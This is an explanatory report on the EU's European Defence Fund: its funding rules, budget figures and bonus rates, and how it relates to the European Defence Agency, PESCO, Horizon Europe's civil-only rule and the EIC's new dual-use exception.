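# The European Defence Fund and its relations with the European Defence Agency, PESCO, Horizon Europe and NATO's DIANA

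## What the European Defence Fund does and which bodies surround it

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is the European Union's programme for joint defence research and development. It runs from 2021 to 2027 and pays companies, research institutes and universities from several countries to develop military technology together, from missile interceptors and tanks to secure communications and drone swarms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, manages the money. National governments remain the buyers and users of the results, and they spend far more on defence research and development than the fund does. The Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) puts the fund's average of €1.14 billion a year at about 11% of all such spending in the EU. However, the fund finances about half of the EU's collaborative defence research.

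Other bodies work alongside the EDF, setting military priorities, running joint projects or backing defence start-ups. Much of the argument about the fund is about where its work should end and theirs should begin.

### How the fund works

The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, created the EDF through *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The fund's stated aim is to make the European defence industry more competitive and innovative, which should make the EU less dependent on outside suppliers.

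Each year the Commission adopts a work programme with topics and budgets, after a committee of national representatives has voted on it. It then publishes calls for proposals, groups of organisations compete, and the Commission picks the winners with the help of independent experts whose names it keeps confidential. It selects projects in the year after the call, and most grant agreements follow by the end of that year, which is why the first EDF projects started only in early 2023. The Commission can skip the competition in exceptional cases, as it did when it gave €80 million to HYDIS², a study of an interceptor against hypersonic missiles.

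A package of defence laws will change part of this cycle. The member states gave it final approval on 9 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Simplification* (2026). One of the laws amends the EDF regulation. The compromise text in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let the Commission plan several years at once, delegate project management to other bodies more freely, and choose from a simpler set of award criteria for each call. The laws enter into force 20 days after publication in the EU's official journal, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU defence laws promise speed, collaboration, and industrial growth* (2026).

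An ordinary project needs at least three organisations from three different countries. At least three of them, based in two or more countries, must be independent of one another, so a corporate group cannot qualify using only its own subsidiaries. The countries may be EU member states or "associated" countries. Norway has long had associated status, and *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) made it possible for Ukraine to gain it. Further rules restrict companies under foreign control. Consortia are usually much larger than the minimum, with an average of 19 participants from eight countries by the European Commission's count. The three-country rule does not cover feasibility studies or disruptive technologies. Projects on disruptive technologies need only two organisations from two countries, according to the Commission's *The European Defence Fund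 in detail*.

The fund supports research actions and development actions. A research action seeks new knowledge, mainly through applied research, and must focus exclusively on defence. In a development action, the consortium works on a new or upgraded product. It may design the product, build a prototype, test it, demonstrate that the design meets its requirements, or obtain a certificate from a national authority. For example, a study of radar-absorbing materials would be a research action, while building a prototype vessel coated with them and testing it at sea would be a development action. The fund can cover the full cost of research, but it pays only a share of most development work beyond the design stage, and governments or the companies themselves must fund the rest.

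Neither kind of action pays for weapons to equip an army, which governments must buy themselves. The European Parliament and Council excluded the production and use of weapons from the definition of a development action, and the EU doesn't own the products or intellectual property that result. Before a consortium can build a prototype with EDF money, it must show that at least two countries intend to buy the final product or use the technology in a coordinated way. Separate EU instruments cover the later stages. According to the Council of the EU's *EU funding for defence*, these include the European defence industry programme (EDIP), which offers €1.5 billion in grants, and SAFE, which lends member states up to €150 billion, chiefly for joint purchases.

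Even at the research stage, the fund cannot support products that international law prohibits, or lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over the decision to select and strike people. It can still fund early warning systems and countermeasures against such weapons. The Commission also screens proposals for ethical problems before it signs a grant. By July 2024 it had screened 142 proposals and sent six to the fuller assessment reserved for serious or complex cases.

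### How much money there is

Published figures for the EDF's budget range from €7 billion to almost €9.5 billion, and most are correct in some sense. The fund started with €7.953 billion in current prices, the amounts that enter each year's budget. EU leaders negotiated in 2018 prices, which exclude later inflation. In those prices, the same sum was €7.014 billion, according to the European Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation establishing the European Defence Fund*. The Commission had proposed €13 billion.

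In February 2024 the legislators added €1.5 billion to the Fund for projects under the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), a scheme that channels money from existing EU programmes into digital, clean and biological technologies. The regulation now sets the total at €9.453 billion, with €3.151 billion for research actions and €6.302 billion for development actions. The split is still one third to two thirds, as it was originally, although the Commission may move up to 20% of either amount to the other.

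The Commission nevertheless puts the fund at €7.3 billion, because some of the EDF's money has gone to other programmes. Its interim evaluation lists €400 million for IRIS², a secure satellite network, €260 million for ammunition production, €10 million for joint procurement and €1.5 billion for EDIP. Subtracting these from €9.453 billion leaves €7.283 billion. The EDIP deduction cancels out the STEP increase. According to Clapp's briefing for the European Parliament, *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*, that extra €1.5 billion was for EDIP and not for more EDF projects.

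Two official web pages give confusing budget figures. The Council of the EU's page gives €7.3 billion as the initial budget and then adds the €1.5 billion, which does not fit the Commission's accounts. The European Commission's page gives €7.3 billion next to a split between research and development that adds up to €8 billion. The amount in the law is €9.453 billion, but €7.3 billion is the better figure for how much the fund can spend on its own projects.

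The law also reserves between 4% and 8% of the total for disruptive technologies, which it defines as those that bring radical change to defence, for example by making existing technologies obsolete. That is between €378 million and €756 million of the €9.453 billion total over seven years. By the time of its interim evaluation, the Commission had given these technologies 4.3% of the budget it had awarded, close to the minimum.

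The 2026 work programme allocates somewhat more, almost €60 million out of about €1 billion. It covers 31 call topics, according to the European Commission's *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025). Half of the budget goes to major military equipment, including a main battle tank, a rocket launcher, a semi-autonomous vessel and an interceptor that works inside the atmosphere. A quarter goes to newer fields such as quantum-secured networks, electronic warfare and AI used with swarms of small robots and drones. The remaining quarter funds the EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), the part of the EDF for start-ups and smaller companies.

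Demand for the Fund's money has risen while the budget has fallen slightly. The Commission received a record 612 proposals for the 2026 calls, according to The Brussels Times's *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026). That was 49% more than the 410 reported in the European Commission's *Record response to European Defence Fund 2025 call* (2025), while the money on offer fell from €1.065 billion to €1.006 billion. Part of the increase in proposals may come from a simpler application form for small companies, whose calls drew especially many proposals, and from Ukrainian applicants, who could apply for the first time. The success rate has fallen from an average of 32% in the earlier rounds to about one in seven in 2025, when the Commission chose 57 of the 410 proposals. These were 32 development projects, with €675 million, and 25 research projects, with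 €332 million, according to defence-industry.eu's *European Commission allocates €1.07 billion to 57 defence projects*. If a similar number win in 2026, fewer than one in ten proposals will succeed. Applicants should learn the results by March 2027.

### The two pilot programmes

Before creating the European Defence Fund (EDF), the Commission tested funding for defence research and development in two separate programmes. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR) had €90 million and was managed on the Commission's behalf by the European Defence Agency, an EU body that answers to the member states' defence ministers. The European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) had €500 million for development, and the Commission was in charge of it. All 18 PADR projects had ended by March 2025, while 24 of the 44 EDIDP projects were still running. The EDF combined research and development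 funding in 2021 and put both under the Commission. The agency lost the role it had in PADR, although the Commission still delegates some individual projects to it.

### The surrounding bodies

Defence ministries use the European Defence Agency (EDA) to identify which military capabilities they lack and set up joint projects to obtain them. The agency produces the Capability Development Plan (CDP), a list of priorities that the member states agree on and that EDF projects have to respect. It is only an observer on the fund's committee.

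Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) is a framework under the EU treaties in which governments make binding commitments on defence and form smaller groups for particular projects. According to the European Defence Agency, 25 member states founded it in December 2017 and approved 34 projects within the first year. Denmark joined in 2023, leaving Malta as the only member state outside it. PESCO has no research budget comparable to the EDF's, but the EDF can cover a higher share of a development action's costs if the action belongs to a PESCO project.

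Horizon Europe is the EU's general research and innovation programme for 2021–2027. It started with a budget of about €95.5 billion, twelve times the EDF's original budget, and the law limited it to civilian research until December 2025. Its European Innovation Council (EIC) gives start-ups grants and equity investment. Horizon Europe's founding regulation also provides for the EDF as a specific programme for defence research, with a separate budget and rules.

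The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) belongs to NATO. It runs competitions for start-ups whose technology has both civilian and military uses, and gives the winners grants, mentoring and access to test centres. Companies from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Türkiye can apply on the same terms as those from EU countries in the alliance.

The NATO Innovation Fund (NIF) is a €1 billion venture capital fund. It buys stakes in young technology companies with the aim of earning a return, whereas DIANA gives grants. The two are legally separate.

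| Body | Who takes part | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | Organisations in EU member states and associated countries | The Commission, after a vote by national representatives | The EU budget; governments and companies share development costs |
| EDA | All 27 EU member states | A steering board of defence ministers | Member states, in proportion to national income |
| PESCO | 26 EU member states | The participating governments | The governments in each project |
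| Horizon Europe | Organisations in EU member states and associated countries | The Commission, with committees of national representatives | The EU budget and associated countries |
| DIANA | All 32 NATO members | A board with a representative of each member | NATO members |
| NIF | 24 NATO members | The fund's own board and managers | The 24 governments, as investors |

### Three disputes

The EDF's current budget period ends in December 2027, and negotiations over a successor have reopened the question of how these bodies should relate to each other. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would repeal the EDF regulation and place defence research inside a larger European Competitiveness Fund. One dispute is whether the Commission, which manages the money, or the member states, which own the armed forces, should steer EDF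 spending. Others are whether civil and defence research should share a programme, and whether Europeans should organise defence innovation through the EU or NATO.

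## Whether the Commission or the member states should steer the fund: the European Defence Agency and PESCO

The case for a fund run by the Commission starts with how little European governments coordinate their defence spending. In 2021, only 18% of their defence investment and procurement was collaborative, according to Clapp. From February 2022 to June 2023, 78% of their defence purchases came from abroad. They also launched two separate programmes for the next generation of fighter aircraft, one involving France, Germany and Spain and the other led by Italy and the United Kingdom. The European Parliament's research service estimates that more cooperation could save €18 billion to €57 billion a year. A common budget encourages cooperation because most companies can get the money only by finding partners in other countries. The fund also matters a great deal to small countries. In the EDF's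 first year, its support equalled or exceeded all national spending on defence research and development in 15 member states.

Daniel Fiott, a defence researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is one of the fund's main defenders. Fiott (2026) concludes that, after five rounds and 282 projects, the EU has established "a genuinely European framework for collaborative defence R&D". According to Clapp, he has also called the idea that EU institutions can't oversee defence projects "no longer tenable". The evidence is mostly about participation, with roughly 600 organisations taking part in a typical year. Fiott accepts that the public data do not yet show how successful the projects are. High participation is good evidence that companies will cooperate for EU money, but it doesn't show whether armies want what they develop.

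Jorge Domecq, then chief executive of the EDA, made the case for the member states in 2018 in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Coherence and focus on capability priorities*. Domecq warned that EDIDP, the EDF's forerunner for development projects, must not become "an EU subsidy scheme for industry". If it ignored the priorities that governments had agreed, it could produce "technologies or equipment that nobody needs and no MoD [ministry of defence] will buy". Conor Kirwan, a project officer at the agency, makes a similar argument in the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), writing of the many new EU instruments that "all roads must lead to Rome", meaning the agreed capability priorities.

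Both sides accept that governments will buy and use the equipment. They disagree about whether governments would cooperate enough without a central budget, and whether its managers would follow military needs or industry's wishes.

### From a military shortfall to a grant

Suppose several navies want unmanned vessels to find and destroy sea mines, so that their crews can stay at a safe distance. This need would normally enter the CDP, the agreed list of capability priorities. The EDA compiles the list from shortfalls that the EU's military committee identifies, the views of the forces that use the equipment, national plans and NATO's defence planning.

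For the Coordinated Annual Review on Defence (CARD), the EDA also asks each ministry about its defence plans and spending, and reports to ministers on where countries could work together.

Governments with similar plans may then set up a PESCO project. One of them proposes it, at least one other must join, and the Council approves it. Belgium has coordinated a project on mine clearance since 2017, and nine other countries take part.

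A project can receive EDF money only if its topic also appears in one of the Commission's annual work programmes, which the Commission drafts in consultation with national representatives, the EDA and the EU's diplomatic service. Article 3 of the EDF regulation ties projects to agreed capability priorities, in particular those in the CDP. The Commission may also take regional and international priorities into account. Article 24 requires the categories of projects in each work programme to be in line with the same priorities.

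Article 34 gives governments their strongest control. Their delegates vote in a committee on the Commission's draft programme by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If there is no such majority for or against the draft, the committee gives no opinion. The EU's general rules would often let the Commission go ahead anyway, but the EDF regulation forbids it, so the Commission must amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee. In practice, the Commission needs a qualified majority in favour, and a large enough minority of governments can block a programme.

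Companies apply once the programme is adopted. A consortium designing a product must base the design on requirements that at least two countries have agreed. For a prototype, it also needs common technical specifications from the countries that will pay for the work or buy the product. After experts evaluate the proposals, the national delegates also vote on the Commission's award decision, under the same rules. E=MCM, an EDF project linked to the Belgian-led PESCO project, went through this process.

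The EDA is an observer on the committee, so it can advise but not vote. Article 8 also prevents the Commission from delegating the choice of winners to the agency. The agency is still quite involved in practice. Its *Annual reports* summary for 2025 includes 42 EDF projects among those the agency supported.

The European Parliament has no vote on the programmes either, and it wants more control. Clapp reports that MEPs have repeatedly asked for work programmes in EU defence industry schemes to be adopted as delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block by objecting. Like the EDA, Parliament wants EDF projects to reflect military requirements that governments have defined together.

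### What the PESCO bonus is worth

A development action that belongs to a PESCO project receives a bonus of up to 10 percentage points on its funding rate. The value of this bonus depends on the activity and on which other bonuses the consortium can claim.

The PESCO bonus matters most for prototypes, where the fund normally pays no more than 20% of eligible costs. A PESCO link can raise that limit to 30%. For a prototype with €50 million in eligible costs, this would raise the maximum grant from €10 million to €15 million.

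The consortium can earn further points if at least 10% of the costs go to small and medium-sized firms. For such firms in countries other than those of the larger recipients, the rate can rise by twice their share of the costs, so a share of 10% earns 20 points. Firms in the same countries as the larger recipients earn one point per percentage point of costs, up to five. The consortium can also earn 10 points by giving at least 15% of the costs to mid-caps, companies too large to count as small or medium-sized but with no more than 3,000 employees. All the bonuses together cannot exceed 35 points.

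| €50 million prototype | Bonus points | Funding rate | EDF grant | Left for governments and companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 20% | €10 million | €40 million |
| PESCO link | 10 | 30% | €15 million | €35 million |
| PESCO link, and 10% of costs to small firms in other countries | 30 | 50% | €25 million | €25 million |
| The same, and 15% of costs to mid-caps | 40, cut to 35 | 55% | €27.5 million | €22.5 million |

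The cap reduces what PESCO is worth to a consortium that already includes many smaller companies. In the last row, the consortium would get €25 million without PESCO, so the link adds only €2.5 million. If small firms in other countries received 12.5% of the costs, that would earn 25 points, and the mid-cap bonus would bring the total to 35, so a PESCO link would add nothing.

The PESCO bonus also adds nothing where the fund already pays the full cost. Feasibility studies, design work and research actions can all receive 100% support, and the bonuses do not apply to research actions. Support for testing, qualification and certification starts at 80%, so the PESCO bonus can raise it to 90%.

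Since December 2025, governments have also been able to fill the gap by transferring some of their money from EU regional programmes to the EDF and using it to cover up to the full cost of prototypes and later development work.

### Whether agreed priorities shape the projects

By law, every work programme must be in line with agreed priorities such as those in the Capability Development Plan, so a match between the plan and the projects is only weak evidence that the plan determined which projects were chosen. The Commission's interim evaluation relied partly on the opinions of people involved in the fund, who considered its priority-setting relevant and well aligned with other initiatives. The Commission still recommended deeper cooperation with the EDA and better alignment with PESCO. It could not assess the fund's final results because no EDF project had finished yet. The final evaluation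 is due by the end of 2031.

Industry's view is similar. In *European Defence Fund (EDF)*, the Swedish defence industry association SOFF credits the fund with getting governments to coordinate their requirements, finances and timetables, but finds the links between the EU's initiatives unclear.

Fiott counts five ground combat projects from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and 15 from the 2023–2025 rounds, while underwater warfare projects rose from none to six. Funding in most other fields stayed steady. In a few areas, therefore, the choice of topics responded to military events, but these counts can't separate the influence of the CDP from that of the war.

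Clapp counts 53 EDF projects with links to PESCO, or 33% of 162. The shares in individual rounds are lower, at 11 of 41 projects in 2022, 14 of 61 in 2023 and 13 of 62 in 2024. The European Commission's *EDF 2025 Call Results* adds 14 of 57 for 2025, which brings the total for 2022 to 2025 to 52 of 221, or just under 24%. The 33% figure may divide the linked projects from four rounds by all the projects from only three, since the first three rounds produced almost exactly 162 projects.

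Even 24% may understate PESCO's importance, because research projects get no bonus for a link. If all 14 linked projects in 2025 were development projects, they made up 44% of the 32 development projects that the Commission selected. The value of the linked projects' grants would better measure how much of the fund PESCO influences, but the Commission's factsheet gives only the number of projects.

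A link also doesn't show which came first, the PESCO project or the prospect of EDF money. The most serious criticism comes from Maxime Cordet (2026), who worked on both schemes at the French defence ministry. Cordet argues in *X-Ray (or Post-Mortem?) of Permanent Structured Cooperation and Insights for European Cooperation* that governments have often created PESCO projects to match topics the EDF was already funding. Cordet calls many of them "empty shells" which exist to earn the bonus. Until recently, the Commission did not systematically check consortia's claims of a PESCO link. A 2024 review of PESCO called for the Commission to ask governments to confirm each link, but this will not help much if the governments themselves have agreed on an artificial one.

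Cordet examined all 83 PESCO projects launched by the end of 2025, using official project pages, interviews, reports and press articles. Only three had met their objectives: one on military mobility, one that created a European medical command and one on unmanned ground vehicles. Another 45 had produced an intermediate result, such as a document of common requirements, and 35 had produced nothing that Cordet counted as a result. Because defence projects take a long time, the 34 oldest, from 2017 and 2018, are a fairer test. They included all three successes, but nearly a third of them had delivered nothing.

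Interest among governments has fallen too. The average number of participants per project, including the coordinator, dropped from 9.1 in the 2017 group to 2.4 in the 2025 group, and no government joined the 2025 projects even as an observer. Germany launched six of that year's 11 projects, and Cordet thinks five of them anticipate EDF topics.

This evidence is stronger on PESCO's slow progress than on the motives behind it. Cordet infers the pursuit of bonuses from the growing share of projects about requirements and development, the lack of activity in some of them, and probably from experience inside the system. A government might also choose such a project because it wants the equipment and needs help to pay for it. Cordet's count of 13 PESCO projects with EDF links but no results is probably too high, because the chart behind it adds up to 59, the total number of linked EDF projects.

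The European Defence Agency (EDA) gives a much more favourable picture in *More PESCO projects enter delivery phase, report shows* (2026). It reports that 30 of the 74 current projects have links to the EDF and that a growing number are moving towards procurement, including the Belgian-led mine clearance project and a semi-autonomous surface vessel. A network of military logistics hubs is already operating. The agency also finds that projects with its expert support tend to make more progress, although better-organised projects may be more likely to ask for help. The EDA is part of PESCO's secretariat, so it is reporting on a scheme it helps to run.

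The two accounts differ less on the facts than on what counts as success and who should get the credit. The EDA lists the Eurodrone, a large surveillance drone, among projects where cooperation continues through OCCAR, an intergovernmental organisation that manages joint arms programmes, but Cordet records no PESCO result for it. ESSOR, a project on secure military radio, led to a common standard, but Cordet credits OCCAR and sees no sign that PESCO made the standard easier to achieve. Hofer and Leuprecht (2026), who also reviewed all 83 projects, conclude that PESCO still faces significant institutional hurdles.

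The European Patrol Corvette is a better example of the system working as its designers intended. Governments launched it as a PESCO project in 2019, and it is linked to two EDF projects. Clapp reports that France, Italy, Spain and Greece have confirmed an interest in buying the ship, and that some have already set aside money.

This money also gives governments their greatest influence over the fund, whatever happens in the committee. Development projects depend on national contributions, which Clapp describes as increasingly hard to secure. Negotiating who pays and who may use the results often causes delays. The Commission can select a prototype, but it usually can't pay for most of it or make anyone buy the finished product. The bonus reduces the amount governments have to find, so it attracts even those with little interest in PESCO. A fixed bonus for a PESCO label is therefore a poor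 way to find out which projects governments really want.

### The five projects of common interest

In September 2026 the member states approved another way to organise large defence projects. The Council of the EU's *European defence industry* (2026) announced the first five European Defence Projects of Common Interest (EDPCIs), which come under EDIP, not the EDF.

| Project | Subject | Countries involved at the proposal stage |
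|---|---|---|
| DECODER | Drones and defences against them | 26 member states and some other countries |
| IMSD | Surveillance at sea, naval systems and protection of seabed infrastructure | 17 |
| SPACE | Military space systems | 16 |
| EU-FIAMD | Connected air and missile defences, with early warning | 16 |
| Eastern Flank Watch | Ground combat, drones, air defence and military mobility on the eastern border | 15 |

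The Commission has more control here than it has in PESCO. Governments submitted nine proposals by the end of May 2026. The Commission assessed them with advice from the EDA and the EU's diplomatic service, and put only five before the Council. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) describes the other four, on robotic ground units, artillery, multi-domain operations and a data space for AI, as not yet clear or mature enough. These four may still receive EDIP money for further preparation. The Commission proposed to take part in all five projects, with the EDA as an observer.

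A European Defence Project of Common Interest (EDPCI) must take account of cooperation within PESCO but does not have to belong to it. Cordet considers this a weak requirement. The Commission describes the maritime project as building on several PESCO and EDA initiatives, and says that the other four take such work into account. The EDPCIs therefore use some of PESCO's work outside its legal framework. Cordet suggests that PESCO could concentrate on military operations if EDIP proves better for developing equipment.

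Governments will still have to provide nearly all the money. Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026) reports €325 million from EDIP for the five projects, whose estimated costs run up to €80 billion each. That total is about 0.4% of the cost of one project of that size. The EU money is meant to help the projects start. The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026) mentions possible later funding from the planned European Competitiveness Fund. A study for the European Parliament (2026) finds that the EDF, PESCO and CARD have brought only incremental progress. According to the study, the new projects are likely to depend on sustained money and commitment from governments, and on a workable balance between EU rules and national ownership.

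### The readiness package and the 2028–2034 budget

The defence readiness package, which the member states approved in October 2026, simplifies the EDF without obviously changing who controls it. Clapp's list of the Commission's original proposals includes clearer rules for grants without a competition, higher thresholds for subcontracting and funding for tests in Ukraine. Neither Clapp nor EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to strengthen Europe’s defence readiness* (2026), which describes June's provisional deal, mentions a change to the funding rates, the PESCO bonus or the committee's vote.

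The package could still shift some influence. If the Commission plans several years at once, national delegates may vote on work programmes less often, which would make each vote more important. More freedom to delegate project management could give the EDA a larger role, though mainly in carrying out projects that others have chosen.

The next long-term budget, for 2028–2034, could bring much bigger changes. The Commission has proposed €131 billion for defence, security and space, five times as much as in the current period. This total covers much more than the EDF, so it is not comparable with the fund's €7.3 billion. Fiott wants substantially more money for the EDF's work, and Parliament has also called for an increase. Fiott also wants better continuity between research, development and procurement.

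The planned repeal of the EDF regulation would remove the requirement to follow the CDP, the PESCO bonus, and the rule that bars the Commission from adopting a programme when the committee gives no opinion. The law on the European Competitiveness Fund would have to include these provisions for them to apply to future grants. Losing the committee rule would affect control of the fund most, because the Commission might then be able to adopt a programme without the support of a qualified majority of member states.

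For the EDA, the talks are more about its role in EU spending than its own budget, which comes from national contributions. EU leaders decided in December 2025 to strengthen the agency, but it could remain an observer when the Commission chooses projects. PESCO has more at stake because its projects could lose their funding bonus. Governments would then have less reason to create projects merely for the extra money, but they would also lose one of the few financial reasons to use PESCO.

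## Whether civil and defence research should be funded separately: Horizon Europe and the 2021 Action Plan

The EDF is legally one of the specific programmes that make up Horizon Europe. But Article 7(1) of the Horizon Europe regulation required the rest of the programme to focus exclusively on civil applications, while EDF research actions must focus exclusively on defence, so neither part could fund the other's work.

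The civil-only rule applied to a project's purpose, not to every possible use of its results. A university team could use Horizon money to build a drone navigation system for inspecting power lines, even if an army might later want it, but not to adapt the system for reconnaissance. According to the European Commission's *First progress report on the implementation of the Action Plan on synergies* (2022), EU programmes could support early research with dual-use (civilian and military) potential. Once a technology was more mature, the law required a project to be either civilian or military.

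Since 2021 the Commission has tried to connect civil and defence research, at first by passing results from one to the other and more recently by relaxing the rule that they be funded separately.

### The 2021 Action Plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on synergies between civil, defence and space industries* (2021) had three aims: to coordinate EU programmes so that they would not pay for the same work twice, to encourage spin-offs, where civilian life benefits from defence research, and to encourage spin-ins, where defence uses civilian results. The Commission nicknamed the plan the "Three-Point Belt Plan" after Nils Bohlin, a Swedish engineer who worked on ejector seats for fighter jets and then designed the modern car seat belt. The Commission expected spin-offs only in the medium to long term, once armed forces no longer needed to protect the technology. It saw more immediate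 promise in spin-ins, because start-ups and other civilian companies were increasingly driving defence innovation.

The plan contained 11 actions, the last three of which were flagship projects.

| Action | What the Commission planned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security planning | A proposal to help police and other security services identify their needs earlier | An internal report, which found that a single planning system for all fields was not feasible |
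| 2. EU programmes | Better coordination and easier access to finance | An internal report |
| 3. Small firms and research organisations | Training, advice and help in entering new markets | Conferences, national contact points and business coaching |
| 4. Critical technologies | An observatory, with a report every two years and technology roadmaps | The observatory exists, and the first roadmaps came in 2025 |
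| 5. Standards | A plan for standards that serve both civil and defence users | Still in preparation in November 2022 |
| 6. Innovation incubator | Support for dual-use ideas and cross-border networks | Became part of EUDIS |
| 7. Cybersecurity | A European competence centre | A centre in Bucharest and a network of national centres |
| 8. Disruptive technologies | New forms of funding to attract start-ups | Became part of EUDIS |
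| 9. Drones | Exchange between civilian and military drone makers | A drone strategy |
| 10. Satellite communications | A secure network for governments and businesses | A proposed law, which led to the IRIS² network |
| 11. Space traffic | Rules and standards to prevent collisions | A policy paper |

The Commission counted actions 1, 2, 7, 9, 10 and 11 as complete by the end of 2022. The count is generous because for most of them "complete" meant that the Commission had written a report, strategy or proposal. The cybersecurity centre and the satellite network are more tangible, but neither does much to move research results between civilian and military projects.

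The observatory was closer to the plan's main purpose, but it has developed slowly. Although the Commission expected in 2022 to have the first roadmaps before the end of 2023, it started issuing them only in 2025. According to the Commission's *The EU Observatory of Critical Technologies*, the observatory was due to have assessed 12 space and defence technologies by then. It does not yet cover civilian technologies.

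In Eurodefense's *Action plan of the European Commission on synergies*, two defence associations warned that roadmaps could waste money if they led only to large flagship projects. They wanted the results to reach the whole defence and security sector and to change EDF funding quickly. However, the observatory's reports are classified, and only EU organisations with a need to know can see the roadmaps. The Commission is using the 2025 roadmaps to plan space research for 2026 and 2027.

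### One spin-in call

The EDF's spin-in calls are the most direct attempt to use civilian results in defence. According to EUDIS, applicants must build on at least one EU-funded civilian project and have the right to use and commercialise its results by the time they sign the grant agreement. The civilian project can still be running, but projects funded only by a national government do not count. The first calls, in 2023, led to four projects, on propulsion, fire-resistant materials, automated security tests and body armour.

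The 2024 call covered only electronic components. It opened in June and closed on 5 November 2024. More than ten months later, the Commission selected ePERFECT, a project to develop processors for military radio-frequency systems such as radar and radio communications. ISD, a Greek chip designer, leads the project, which starts from the company's HPDP80 chip. Users can reconfigure this chip for different tasks, and it picks out relevant data from a continuous stream and analyses it in real time. ISD intends to share the new processor's capabilities with equipment makers across Europe.

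The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.9.2025* (2025) awarded ePERFECT up to €22.4 million, its full estimated cost. A rival €25 million proposal led by the Swedish company Saab also met the criteria but went on the reserve list because there was not enough money. The decision doesn't name the civilian projects behind ePERFECT, so it doesn't show how much the project draws on earlier EU spending.

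Spin-in calls are a small part of the EDF, and their budget varies a lot. ePERFECT received about 2.5% of the €883 million that the Commission awarded in that round. For 2025, Welcomeurope's *EUROPEAN DEFENCE FUND* lists €40 million for spin-in research and another €98 million for spin-in development. The figure for 2026 is €50 million, which covers the protection of cables and other seabed infrastructure, and a military turbofan engine that can run on kerosene, hydrogen or sustainable aviation fuel.

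Civilian technology also enters the EDF through ordinary calls. In 2022 the Commission cited 5G COMPAD, which designed a military communication system based on 5G, as an early example of a spin-in. 5G COMPAD 2.0, led by Saab, received almost €25 million in the 2024 round under an ordinary development call. Counting only the dedicated calls therefore understates how much civilian technology the fund takes up.

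Even so, this process is slow, because a team with a promising civilian result must wait for a suitable topic, form a defence consortium and win a second competition. In 2024, teams could enter a spin-in call only if their results related to electronic components.

### The case for each side

The Commission's 2022 progress report recommended changing the rules on dual-use research. In January 2024 the Commission published a white paper with three options for the years after 2027: improving the links between the existing programmes, removing the exclusive focus on civil applications from selected parts of Horizon Europe's successor, or creating a separate programme for dual-use research. European university associations generally preferred the first option, which would have kept the civil-only rule.

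Part of the case for separate funding is about openness. Researchers in a civilian programme normally publish their findings and work with colleagues in many countries. Horizon Europe's associated countries include the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea, whereas the only non-EU countries the EDF admits are Ukraine and those in the European Economic Area (EEA), such as Norway. Defence work also brings secrecy. The Commission found that companies and governments did not readily share information about critical technologies with its observatory, because much of it was sensitive.

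The worry about foreign partners is realistic. When the European Parliament and Council opened part of the EIC to dual-use projects in December 2025, they allowed the Commission to limit which associated countries could take part in those projects and, in exceptional cases, to exclude companies under foreign control. These restrictions do not apply to purely civilian projects, but a programme with more dual-use projects would probably have more calls that exclude some partners.

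Researchers may also object to military work on ethical grounds. Some German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to research for peaceful purposes. A civil-only programme lets their staff apply for EU money without checking each call for military aims. However, it can't control how the results are later used. Anyone can read a published paper, and a defence consortium that wants to use the results needs permission only from their owner, which may be a university or company rather than the scientists who did the work.

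Supporters of opening the programme reply that the line between civil and defence research is hard to draw, especially in basic technology. Artificial intelligence, microelectronics and robotics have uses in both fields. If defence companies cannot build on civilian research, the public may pay for the same work twice. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, called the division "very often artificial", as Greenacre reported in *Horizon Europe will be ‘dual use by default,’ Zaharieva says* (2025).

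A study for the European Parliament's science and technology panel also favours giving dual-use technologies priority in the 2028–2034 budget. The European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) previewed the study's findings on seven groups of technologies. In quantum technology, for example, Europe has one of the world's highest concentrations of researchers but only about 10% of patents, compared with 49% for the United States. Nadine Whelpton, who co-wrote the study, thinks the main barrier is a shortage of risk capital for growing companies.

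That diagnosis supports investing in companies more than changing the rules for university research. Removing the civil focus from a physics grant would not help a start-up pay for a factory. The Commission also found in 2022 that the law already allowed early research with dual-use potential and caused most of the difficulty at later stages. The case for opening civil funding to defence work is therefore strongest for companies close to selling a product and weaker for basic research, where secrecy and limits on foreign partners would also do the most harm.

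### The exception for the EIC

Regulation (EU) 2025/2653, in force since 23 December 2025, made the EU's first exception to Horizon Europe's civil-only rule. It relaxes the rule for the EIC Accelerator, which supports start-ups and small companies with risky new products. The exception includes STEP Scale Up, a scheme that buys stakes in companies that need larger sums to grow. The rest of Horizon Europe, from basic science to collaborative projects, keeps its civil focus.

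Companies could not use the exception until 17 June 2026, when the Commission amended the EIC's work programme. Science|Business's *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence* gives this as the date the regulation took effect, but the regulation was already almost six months old.

The amended work programme offers separate routes for dual-use and defence companies. To get dual-use funding, a company needs a credible commercial case in both civilian and defence markets. UFSN's *Dual-use and defence technologies*, a Danish guide to the scheme, explains that a technology's potential for both uses is not enough. A defence company can instead apply to a special €100 million call without showing that it has civilian customers.

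| | EIC Accelerator (dual-use) | STEP Scale Up (dual-use) | STEP Scale Up Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Up to €2.5 million | None | None |
| Equity investment | Up to €10 million | €10–30 million | €10–30 million |
| Required market | Civilian and defence | Civilian and defence | Defence alone is enough |
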